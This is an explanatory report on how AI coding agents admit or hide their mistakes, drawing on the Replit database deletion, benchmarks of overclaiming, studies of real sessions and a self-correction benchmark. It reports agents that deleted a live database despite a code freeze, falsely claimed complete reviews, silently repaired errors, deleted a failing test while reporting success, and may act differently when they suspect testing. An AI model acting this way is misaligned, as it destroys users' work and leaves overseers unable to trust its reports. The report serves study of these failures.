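# Why language-model agents admit mistakes poorly, and how the wording of questions affects it

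## What it takes for an agent to admit a mistake

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works through a task in many steps, using tools that may let it edit files, run code or query a database. It then reports to the user who set the task. Agents make errors, and the user often has little information about the work beyond the agent's own account. People often claim that agents tend to justify their errors instead of admitting them, and that negatively worded questions push agents toward negative answers. An admission here is a statement by the model that a particular earlier claim or action of its own was wrong.

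In a widely reported case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform that turns plain-language requests into software. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands that wiped a live database (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

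In its first message on the subject, the agent said that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened" to clear the data, according to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*. Lemkin then asked directly, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes, repeating the question almost word for word. It then listed what had gone wrong, including "I panicked instead of thinking", and rated the severity of its actions 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score.

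The confession was wrong on the point that mattered most to Lemkin, because a rollback did restore the data. When he asked whether it could, the agent replied that the deletion was irreversible because its command had dropped the tables and replaced them with empty ones. Lemkin wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

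Lemkin called this lying, but the agent may have lacked the right documentation. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start documentation describes how a rollback also reverses changes to the database. A model without the relevant page can still give a confident wrong answer about recovery, with no motive to deceive. The wording of the exchange comes from screenshots that Lemkin posted. The deletion is better supported, because Masad confirmed it publicly.

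### How an agent's conversation is built

Whether an agent can report its own error depends partly on what the model receives as input when it writes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a coding agent whose turn begins with a message from the user. The model may then call tools many times, but every turn ends with a message to the user, such as a note that it has added the file the user wanted. An admission would normally have to appear in that closing message. Agents also overclaim in these messages. For example, the day before the deletion, according to The Register, Lemkin was already complaining of fake data and false reports about a unit test.

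Software joins the messages, tool calls and tool results into one long text and gives each piece a role label that shows where it came from. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the format of its gpt-oss models lists five labels: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. "Assistant" marks the model's own output, and "tool" marks what a tool returned. The text ends with a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

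The model retains nothing of the conversation between requests. By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer resends the entire history each time, although a newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store it. Either way, the model's input includes its own earlier statements, along with the user's statements and the tool results, so a false statement it made earlier is part of what it uses to write the next one. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that a model that has called the user "bro" once is much more likely to do it again. By the same logic, a model that has called its code correct may be more likely to call it correct again, although the tool results in the same text may push it the other way.

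The role label on a message is only text. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that they can write such messages themselves. Experimenters can therefore put the same wrong sentence under the user's label or the model's and compare how the model responds. For the same reason, the label is weak evidence of who wrote a message, and a model usually has no separate log to check whether it wrote a sentence that appears under its own label.

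Part of the record may also be missing. Many current models produce private reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI advises developers to drop that reasoning from the history once the model has given its final answer, except for reasoning that led to a tool call. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which inputs and outputs carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. Anthropic instead asks developers to send back the model's response unchanged, including any blocks of reasoning. If the reasoning has been dropped, a model asked "why did you do that?" can see the action but not what led up to it. It will usually give a reason anyway. "I panicked" may be such a reason, and nothing in the published exchange connects it to any process that ran before the deletion.

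### From an error to its repair

Suppose a shop asks an agent to apply a discount to orders of $100 or more. The agent writes the condition `total > 100`, which excludes orders of exactly $100, and incorrectly reports that orders of $100 or more now get the discount. Before the shop can rely on a correction, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the error, admit it, and fix it, and it can fail at any of these steps.

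Detection fails if the agent tests its code only with orders of $50 and $150. Both tests pass, nothing in the transcript contradicts the report, and the agent moves on.

Suppose the shop then adds a test for an order of exactly $100, and the test fails. The agent has detected a problem but may look for the cause in the wrong place. It might blame the function that rounds prices and rewrite that, leaving the faulty comparison unchanged. If it then apologizes for the rounding function, it is apologizing for an error it did not make.

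The agent may also find the comparison, change it to `total >= 100`, and end its turn with a message that it has tidied up the discount logic. This is silent repair, in which the agent fixes an error without saying that its earlier report was wrong. The corrected code would pass every test, but some customers paid full price while the shop trusted the first report, and nobody has told the shop to look for them.

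Finally, the agent may say plainly that its comparison was wrong but still not fix it properly. For example, it may correct the condition on the checkout page but miss a copy of it in the code that prints invoices.

Experiments show that a model can have one of these abilities without another. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (2025) studies retraction, meaning a model's unprompted admission of an error straight after making it. It reports that models rarely retract wrong answers, even ones they can recognise as wrong when asked in a separate conversation. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model was treating an answer as correct while producing it. Models retracted only when the probe indicated that they were treating the answer as incorrect at that moment, and this state often did not match the knowledge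 the same models showed when asked plain factual questions. So a model that seems to be keeping quiet about an error may have failed to detect it, because it was not applying what it knows to its own text.

The same doubt applies to the Replit exchange. When the agent wrote that "something happened", it had detected the empty database, but the screenshots don't show whether it had failed to trace the loss to its own command or had traced it and not said so. Its mistake about the rollback concerned the repair. If Lemkin had believed it, the data would have been lost needlessly even though the agent had accurately admitted what it did.

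### When conceding is the mistake

When a user questions an agent's claim, there are four possible outcomes, because the claim may be right or wrong and the agent may defend it or concede.

| | Model defends | Model concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | Stubborn defence | Correct admission |
| **Answer is right** | Correct defence | False admission |

People mostly complain about agents that stubbornly defend their mistakes. False admission, in which the model admits to an error it did not make, attracts less anger because it sounds like humility. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* asked ChatGPT, in new conversations, to account for advice it had never given. ChatGPT apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for advising the trade of a cow for three beans. It also apologised in a more ordinary case, which is harder to read as playing along with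 a joke. Told that it had advised planting radishes too late in the season, it explained that it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, although it had given no advice at all. These are one person's examples and give no rate, but they show that a model can make a fluent and specific apology for an error it did not make.

Lemkin's question to the Replit agent also stated the offence and invited the agent to agree. The agent's yes was true, as Masad's statement later confirmed, but it was weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot may admit just as readily to an offence that never happened. Parts of the confession were false, including the agent's claim that the data was permanently lost.

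A high rate of admission is not enough. Suppose a model has given 100 answers, 80 of them right, and the user objects to every one. If the model always concedes, it admits all 20 of its errors and would get full marks on a test that included only wrong answers. But it also retracts 80 correct answers, so four in five of its admissions are false. The user learns nothing from these admissions, because the chance that a given answer was wrong is 20% both before and after the model concedes. A model that never concedes is equally uninformative. Concessions are useful only if the model concedes at different rates when it is wrong and when it is right, so any formal score for admission has to include both rates.

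When a chatbot gives up a correct answer, the user is left with a wrong belief, but an agent that gives up correct code is also likely to change it. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing more about these tools, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database instead of relying on them. Challenging an agent is sensible when the user can check the result independently, as Lemkin did by running the rollback. Without such a check, a challenge helps only if the model gives way more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

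Declining to answer differs from admitting a mistake, because a model that replies "I don't know", or refuses a request on policy grounds, has made no claim that it could later take back. A model might be good at declining questions beyond its knowledge and still never correct the wrong answers it does give. Anthropic also marks Claude's refusals with a special code and details of the type of policy involved, whereas a developer looking for admissions needs a person or another model to read and classify ordinary prose. In a less clear case, a model under challenge may say that the question is difficult and opinions vary. This withdraws its support for the earlier answer without calling it wrong, so it is not an admission under the definition used here.

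### What "negative framing" can mean

The claim that agents justify their errors is about how the model defends its wrong answers, which are in the top row of the table. To test it, researchers need cases in which they know the model was wrong. To test the claim about negative wording, they need to ask the same question in a positive and a negative form, with the facts held fixed. The Replit exchange supports neither claim, because the agent conceded as soon as Lemkin asked directly, and nobody asked it the same thing in other words.

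In answer to a yes-or-no question, "No" can either admit a mistake or defend it, depending on the wording. If the shop asks "Is that correct?" about the false report on the discount, the accurate answer is no. The accurate answer to "That is not correct, is it?" is also no in ordinary English, but the accurate answer to "Is that wrong?" is yes. A model that merely favours the word "No" would therefore seem candid when asked "Is that correct?" and stubborn when asked "Is that wrong?", even though it knows the same things about the code in both cases.

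People use "negative framing" loosely, for at least four things. A negated question contains a grammatical denial, as in "That is not correct, is it?", but can still be friendly. A leading question that names a wrong answer, such as "The fault is in the rounding function, isn't it?", may mislead the model by suggesting that answer. Leading questions can also name the right answer, as Lemkin's did. A challenge doubts or rejects an answer the model has already given, as in "I don't think that's right", so it cannot occur in a single-question test. A hostile tone involves insults, capital letters and blame, and can accompany any of the other three. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capitals before the deletion.

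A result about one of these does not carry over to the rest. If a model backs down when a user says "I don't think that's right", the cause may be the disagreement rather than the word "don't". Advice about tone is especially likely to go beyond the evidence. Goedecke argues from the Replit case that users should not force a model to confess, because filling a conversation with the model's admitted mistakes makes further mistakes more likely, and recommends a matter-of-fact correction or a fresh start. The mechanism is plausible, since the model takes its earlier messages as input. But Goedecke offers no measurements, and the argument is about future mistakes, so it is still unknown from this case whether anger makes a model more or less likely to admit the mistake it has just made.

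## How coding agents report unfinished and failed work

A coding agent can first disclose a failure in the report that ends its turn. If it has skipped part of the task, saying so there is a disclosure rather than an admission, because it has not yet made a false statement. If it instead reports the work as complete, the report is false, and a user who trusts it has no reason to challenge it. Studies published between August and November 2026 measured how often coding agents misreport their work in this way. The rates range from about 2% to about 80%, largely because the studies counted different things.

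### A file review that agents could have finished

The highest rate comes from OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks that Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). In two tasks the agent reviews text, either to plan a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents or to vet 240 mathematical proofs. The other three, with 100 to 221 files each, are a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The agent has to deliver a one-page brief and say how it scoped its review, so an agent that doesn't mention unread files has left out something the user asked for.

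The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files. Each collection fits within the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model they tested. They ran the eight proprietary models in their developers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

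To compare a report with the transcript, the researchers first used ordinary software to find lines of text that occur in only one file. If at least one such line appeared in a tool result, the file counted as "touched", even if a subagent (a helper agent that takes on part of the task) had read it. This is a generous test. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines, and none of these could count as misleading.

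A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified each incomplete run by whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, failed to mention the gap, or disclosed it. The model received the agent's final message, any report the agent had saved, and the list of files the agent had and had not touched. Smyth and colleagues call a disclosure an "admission", using the word more broadly than this report does.

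Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those runs (80.4%), they misled the user in their reports. They falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and did not mention the untouched files in the other 213. The table gives the number of runs with each result, out of 100 for each model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40.

| Model | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
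|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
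| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of a full review, but in 54 runs it didn't mention that it had skipped files. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, it always either disclosed this or explicitly denied it. A test that counted only explicit false claims would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the twelve models, although its reports were misleading in 76% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Opus 5.

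Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading them all in full. The omissions are harder to classify. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its contents. Full disclosure was possible, since in another proof review Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

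The researchers had the judge model give each verdict eight times, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of the incomplete runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a full review or just not mentioned the gap, so they barely affect the 80.4% figure. However, repeated verdicts measure the model's consistency, not whether human readers would agree with it.

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response disabled. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read completely and only 1.8% of the others, so the misses came from incomplete reading, not from the false claim itself. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed the most, 76.8%,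 partly because disclosure was more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But a user who reads that 113 proofs are unread knows where to look next. When Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read all the infrastructure files, it had skipped 22 of them, including the one with the disabled alarm response, and its report gave the user no reason to check.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Subagents helped with the reading, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. Users were still better off with subagents, because misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

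These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus models on them, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real sessions

Three other studies used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents on their own projects. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled sessions at random and compared one report from each with the record of the preceding work. One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. They counted a claim as "unfaithful" if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established.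 The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the same researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded or corrected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change) the user wanted updated had not changed.

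Another 13.3% misreported something the agent had observed. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list now had 14. A further 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, such as blaming one audio component for silent playback when no test had isolated it. The last type, at 8.3%, applied real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, one agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two types.

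In most of these examples the agent had done real work, and some of its checks had passed. A user who sees 225 passing tests has good evidence about the code those tests cover, but none about where the agent sent that code. An evaluation that scores only the finished code would also miss the false report, so Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the code and the report separately. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, since an agent could then score well by withdrawing true claims along with the false ones.

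Resolving a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and tool time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they do not measure how long the developer spent working on the problem. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work rather than with the report, but the comparison does not show how much.

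Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims that the record could confirm or refute, looks for the relevant evidence in the transcript, and returns a verdict on each claim with its reasons. It does not see anything the user said after the report. The researchers compared it with the same model given the full transcript and a simple request to find unfaithful claims:

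| | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 59.71% | 78.75% |
| FaithDetector | 86.98% | 90.93% |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, a score averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple request. It still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one in eleven of its alarms was false. In one false alarm, it objected that an agent had not confirmed that a file existed, though a successful installation normally creates that file. The test covered 2,356 claims, all from SWE-chat, and the researchers acknowledge that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors, so it is uncertain how well the detector would work on a company's private code.

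*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the same collection. Zhang's team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a language model with a detailed rubric to look for "overselling", where an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own use of coding agents. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, if the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

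### How much of the work a report mentions

A report can also leave the user uninformed without containing anything false. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs across SWE-chat's 5,851 sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

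The first figure sounds worse than it is. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A report with those numbers could not score above 7%, even if one claim accurately described updates to a dozen files. Any useful summary also leaves out most of the file searches and retries. Coverage was only about 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so low coverage does little to predict bad work.

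In 2,327 sessions, the researchers could compare the agent's stated plan, its actions and its final report. The report tended to match the actions when the agent followed its plan, but the further the agent strayed, the more the report resembled the plan. For instance, an agent might plan to edit a file and run the tests, skip the tests, and then report doing both. The correlation between straying from the plan and reporting it anyway was fairly strong, at 0.55, although the method sorted actions into only six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

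Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the measurement failed its validation check. They had a language model decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle, then labelled 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model judged 67% of the 99 supported, but they found support for only 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. One claim that failed the human check was "All tests pass", which an agent wrote after searching the test files without running them.

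This failure calls for caution about other studies that use a model as a judge, because a judge that is too lenient misses false reports. The OverclaimBench judge had an easier job, since software had already established which files the agent touched and the judge only had to interpret what the agent said about them. Yang and colleagues based their 37.24% on human labels. Zhang's figures depend more on a model's judgement, and the team took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases, so their count may be low.

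### Why the rates run from 2% to 80%

The studies divide different kinds of failure by different totals.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that hid unread files | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that hid unread files | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any unfaithful claim | 435 reports from real sessions | 37.24% |
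| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |

The 80.4% figure excludes runs in which the agent had nothing to disclose. Across all OverclaimBench runs, 54.6% of reports misled the user, and 35.9% contained an explicit false claim of a full review. These rates also come from tasks that made skipping files tempting, whereas real sessions include many short jobs that take little more effort to finish than to claim as finished.

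Severity probably accounts for most of the drop from 37.24% to 1.8%, since both figures come from SWE-chat. The miscounted list of 14 items is an unfaithful claim under Yang and colleagues' definition, but Zhang would not count it as severe because it is neither blatant and persistent nor consequential. The choice of unit has the opposite effect. A session can contain several reports, so under the same definition, the share of sessions with at least one bad report should be higher than the share of individual reports that are bad.

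The measured rate also depends on which sessions are sampled. Zhang's team applied the same rubric to both collections and found a rate 18 times higher in SWE-chat than in Transluce's own sessions. The two groups of users may have given their agents different tasks, used different models or supervised them differently. Zhang warns against using these data to compare models, because the sessions were not assigned to models at random. SWE-chat is also a biased sample, because it covers developers who chose to record their work on public projects and may omit sessions whose output they abandoned.

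Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. This does not mean that 22.58% of sessions contained a false report.

Individual verdicts can also depend on how a reader weighs different parts of a message. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, confirmed 13 of 15 suspected cases of overclaiming after closer reading. In one of the 13, the agent opened its message by saying that it had implemented both functions, then added that its own tests were failing because a software package was missing. The study counted this as an overclaim because of the opening, but another reader might reasonably have called it a disclosure.

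### What developers measure

Developers now look for the same behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety documents, released with its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. A developer's score can be compared with an OverclaimBench rate only if the tasks and definitions match.

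OpenAI has also tried to train the behaviour out. It attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting that they had failed. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. There is no version of GPT-5.6 without the training for comparison, so it may still have had some effect. But the result suggests that honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

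Developers also release new models faster than researchers publish these studies. OverclaimBench tested Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on November 9. Anthropic's testers found that the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones, but an agent's report can be clearly written and still misdescribe its work.

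Test results for the newest models are also hard to interpret because the models may suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined internal readings from Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, during automated audits of its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic's card for the model gives little indication of the size or direction of the effect. If a model reports more honestly when it suspects a test, staged tests will overstate its honesty. Smyth and colleagues raise the same concern about their own benchmark, and they kept its prompts neutral to reduce the risk.

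### Whether the agents meant to mislead

A report that contradicts the transcript is false regardless of why the model wrote it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming in a way that requires no judgement about intent, and their paper does not test whether the models knew their reports were misleading. The transcript shows which files the model opened, so the evidence was usually in its input. But a model can have information in its input without using it when it writes a particular sentence, much as the models in the retraction research failed to apply what they knew.

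Delegation makes this harder to judge because subagents typically return condensed summaries, so the main agent may not know which files they skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. This may be one reason the remaining incomplete reviews were more often misleading when the researchers required the main agent to use subagents.

The proof reviews suggest another way a model could make a false claim without meaning to. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with a defective proof, in some reports it certified the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers' interpretation is that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the standard version instead of checking the one in the file. This cannot explain the agent's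 claim to have read 239 proofs it never opened.

One of Zhang's cases gives the strongest evidence that a model knew about a failure it didn't report. An agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it could not get to work. In its private reasoning just before the report, it noted that it had removed the test and that most of the core functionality was intact. It then told the user, with a green tick, that the integration tests were converted. The case does not show whether the model omitted this to deceive the user or because it considered the deletion a minor detail. Zhang's 1.8% is also not a count of deliberate deception, because a case could qualify as severe through its consequences alone.

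Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two explanations that require no intention to deceive. Graders may have preferred reports that sounded complete, so training would have penalised agents for disclosing problems. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then not have taught them the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it, and this would show only on harder tasks.

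The data also provide little evidence about whether agents defend their errors once someone points them out. Yang and colleagues' 339 claims cannot provide a rate, because the set includes only claims that the agent conceded or corrected. One of those cases shows why a late concession is weak evidence of an earlier lie. An agent had added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The agent re-examined its code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code was discarding every command because each one began with a comment.

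## Why models miss errors in their own text that they correct in a user's

Language models often correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error uncorrected in their own text. The agent that promised working database tables, for example, might have found its error sooner if the user had written the code and asked the agent to check it. The gap is large when researchers insert errors into a model's text, but much less certain for errors that models make themselves.

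### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured the gap by placing the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One item pairs the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the wrong answer "The answer is 3." When the user's message contained both, the model replied that the answer was 2. When the user only asked the question and the model had to continue a reply that opened with the wrong answer, it ended the message without correcting the error.

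The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", pairs 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with obviously wrong answers. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school-level word problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put a mistake into each worked solution, such as a misread quantity or an arithmetic slip, and a second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong result. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had actually made.

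Tsui counted an error as corrected if the model went on to reach the right final answer, whether or not it acknowledged the mistake. The benchmark therefore measures repair, including silent repair, and not admission. The score compares the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on the model's own errors ÷ accuracy on the user's errors)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's text and 20% of the time when it is in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, meaning it fails to correct about three quarters of the errors it would have corrected for a user. A score of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative score means it does better with its own errors. The score doesn't measure how capable the model is, since it is a ratio and accuracies of 8% and 2% would also give 0.75.

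Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that answered without reasoning privately first. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the share of errors they corrected, including after Tsui added "Wait" to the model's own text.

| Dataset | In the user's text | In the model's own text | In its own text, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (trivial questions) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC (word problems) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
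| PRM800K-SC (harder maths) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The trivial questions are the clearest evidence that models miss their own errors for some reason other than ignorance, since a model that can correct a user's "1 + 1 = 3" knows how to add. The gap also appears outside arithmetic, averaging 62.8% when Tsui gave four of the models logic puzzles and questions that required keeping track of objects.

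Tsui could also write the start of the reply for two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's text but only 42.7% of those in its own. It corrected 65.5% of its own errors in the harder word problems, so difficulty cannot explain its low rate on the trivial ones.

### How one word closes most of the gap

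When Tsui added "Wait" after the inserted error, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%, which would bring it from 64.5% to about 7%. Without private reasoning, one of the models, Qwen3-32B, corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching on its reasoning mode instead raised it to 89.4%. Since "Wait" contains no information about what is wrong, the model evidently already had the ability to correct these errors.

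The results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, because every item in the benchmark contains an error.

Tsui traces the gap to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several public collections of such examples. In five ordinary collections, the typical example had none, and an example at the 95th percentile had only one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on the ordinary collections learns from many polished answers and few that contain a mistake and then correct it. The models' replies fit this account. On the word problems, they used almost three times as many of these words when responding to a user's error as when responding to their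 own.

To test the explanation, Tsui further trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, but the model got better at correcting its own mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of rechecking rather than new facts.

Part of that reduction in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors. On the word problems, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. On the trivial questions, accuracy on the user's errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8%. If accuracy on the user's errors had held steady, the reduction would still have been large, but smaller than the one reported.

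Tsui also looked for the gap in the internal workings of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which represent text as long lists of numbers. He recorded these numbers at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's text and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference. He then used this average for steering, which means changing the numbers while the model runs. Shifting them toward the pattern for a user's error raised Llama's accuracy on its own errors in the word problems from 1.9% to 31.4%. After a shift of the same size in a random direction, accuracy was 2.8%.

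This is good evidence that the model's internal record of where a statement came from affects whether it corrects that statement. However, steering recovered only about half of the 65.2% correction rate that Llama achieved on a user's errors. On the trivial questions, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 48.6% with steering, then fell to 27.3% at the strongest setting. At that strength, Llama sometimes wrote the label for a new assistant message before making the correction, as if its own text had become a message to answer. "Wait" hardly moved the model's internal numbers in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

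### The errors models make themselves

All these results come from errors that somebody else put into the model's text. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made on their own and had not corrected. The blind spot formula is not useful here because the models' accuracy on these errors is zero by definition. Tsui instead presented each error in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the collection.

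The models could demonstrably have fixed between 4% and 11% of the natural errors. Tsui calls this a lower bound, because a model that also fails on the user's version may lack the knowledge or may have it and not use it. Still, about nine in ten errors remained uncorrected when they were moved into the user's message. The samples were small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and some came from very hard competition problems. Without those problems, the figure rose to 10.5–12.5% in one of the collections.

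Question difficulty helps explain the contrast with the inserted errors. Inserted errors fall on questions that the model can mostly answer, while natural errors fall on questions it gets wrong, many of which are beyond its ability. The 64.5% figure therefore reflects how well models use an ability they have. It does not mean that agents could fix two thirds of their mistakes if they treated them as someone else's, and Tsui warns against reading it as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

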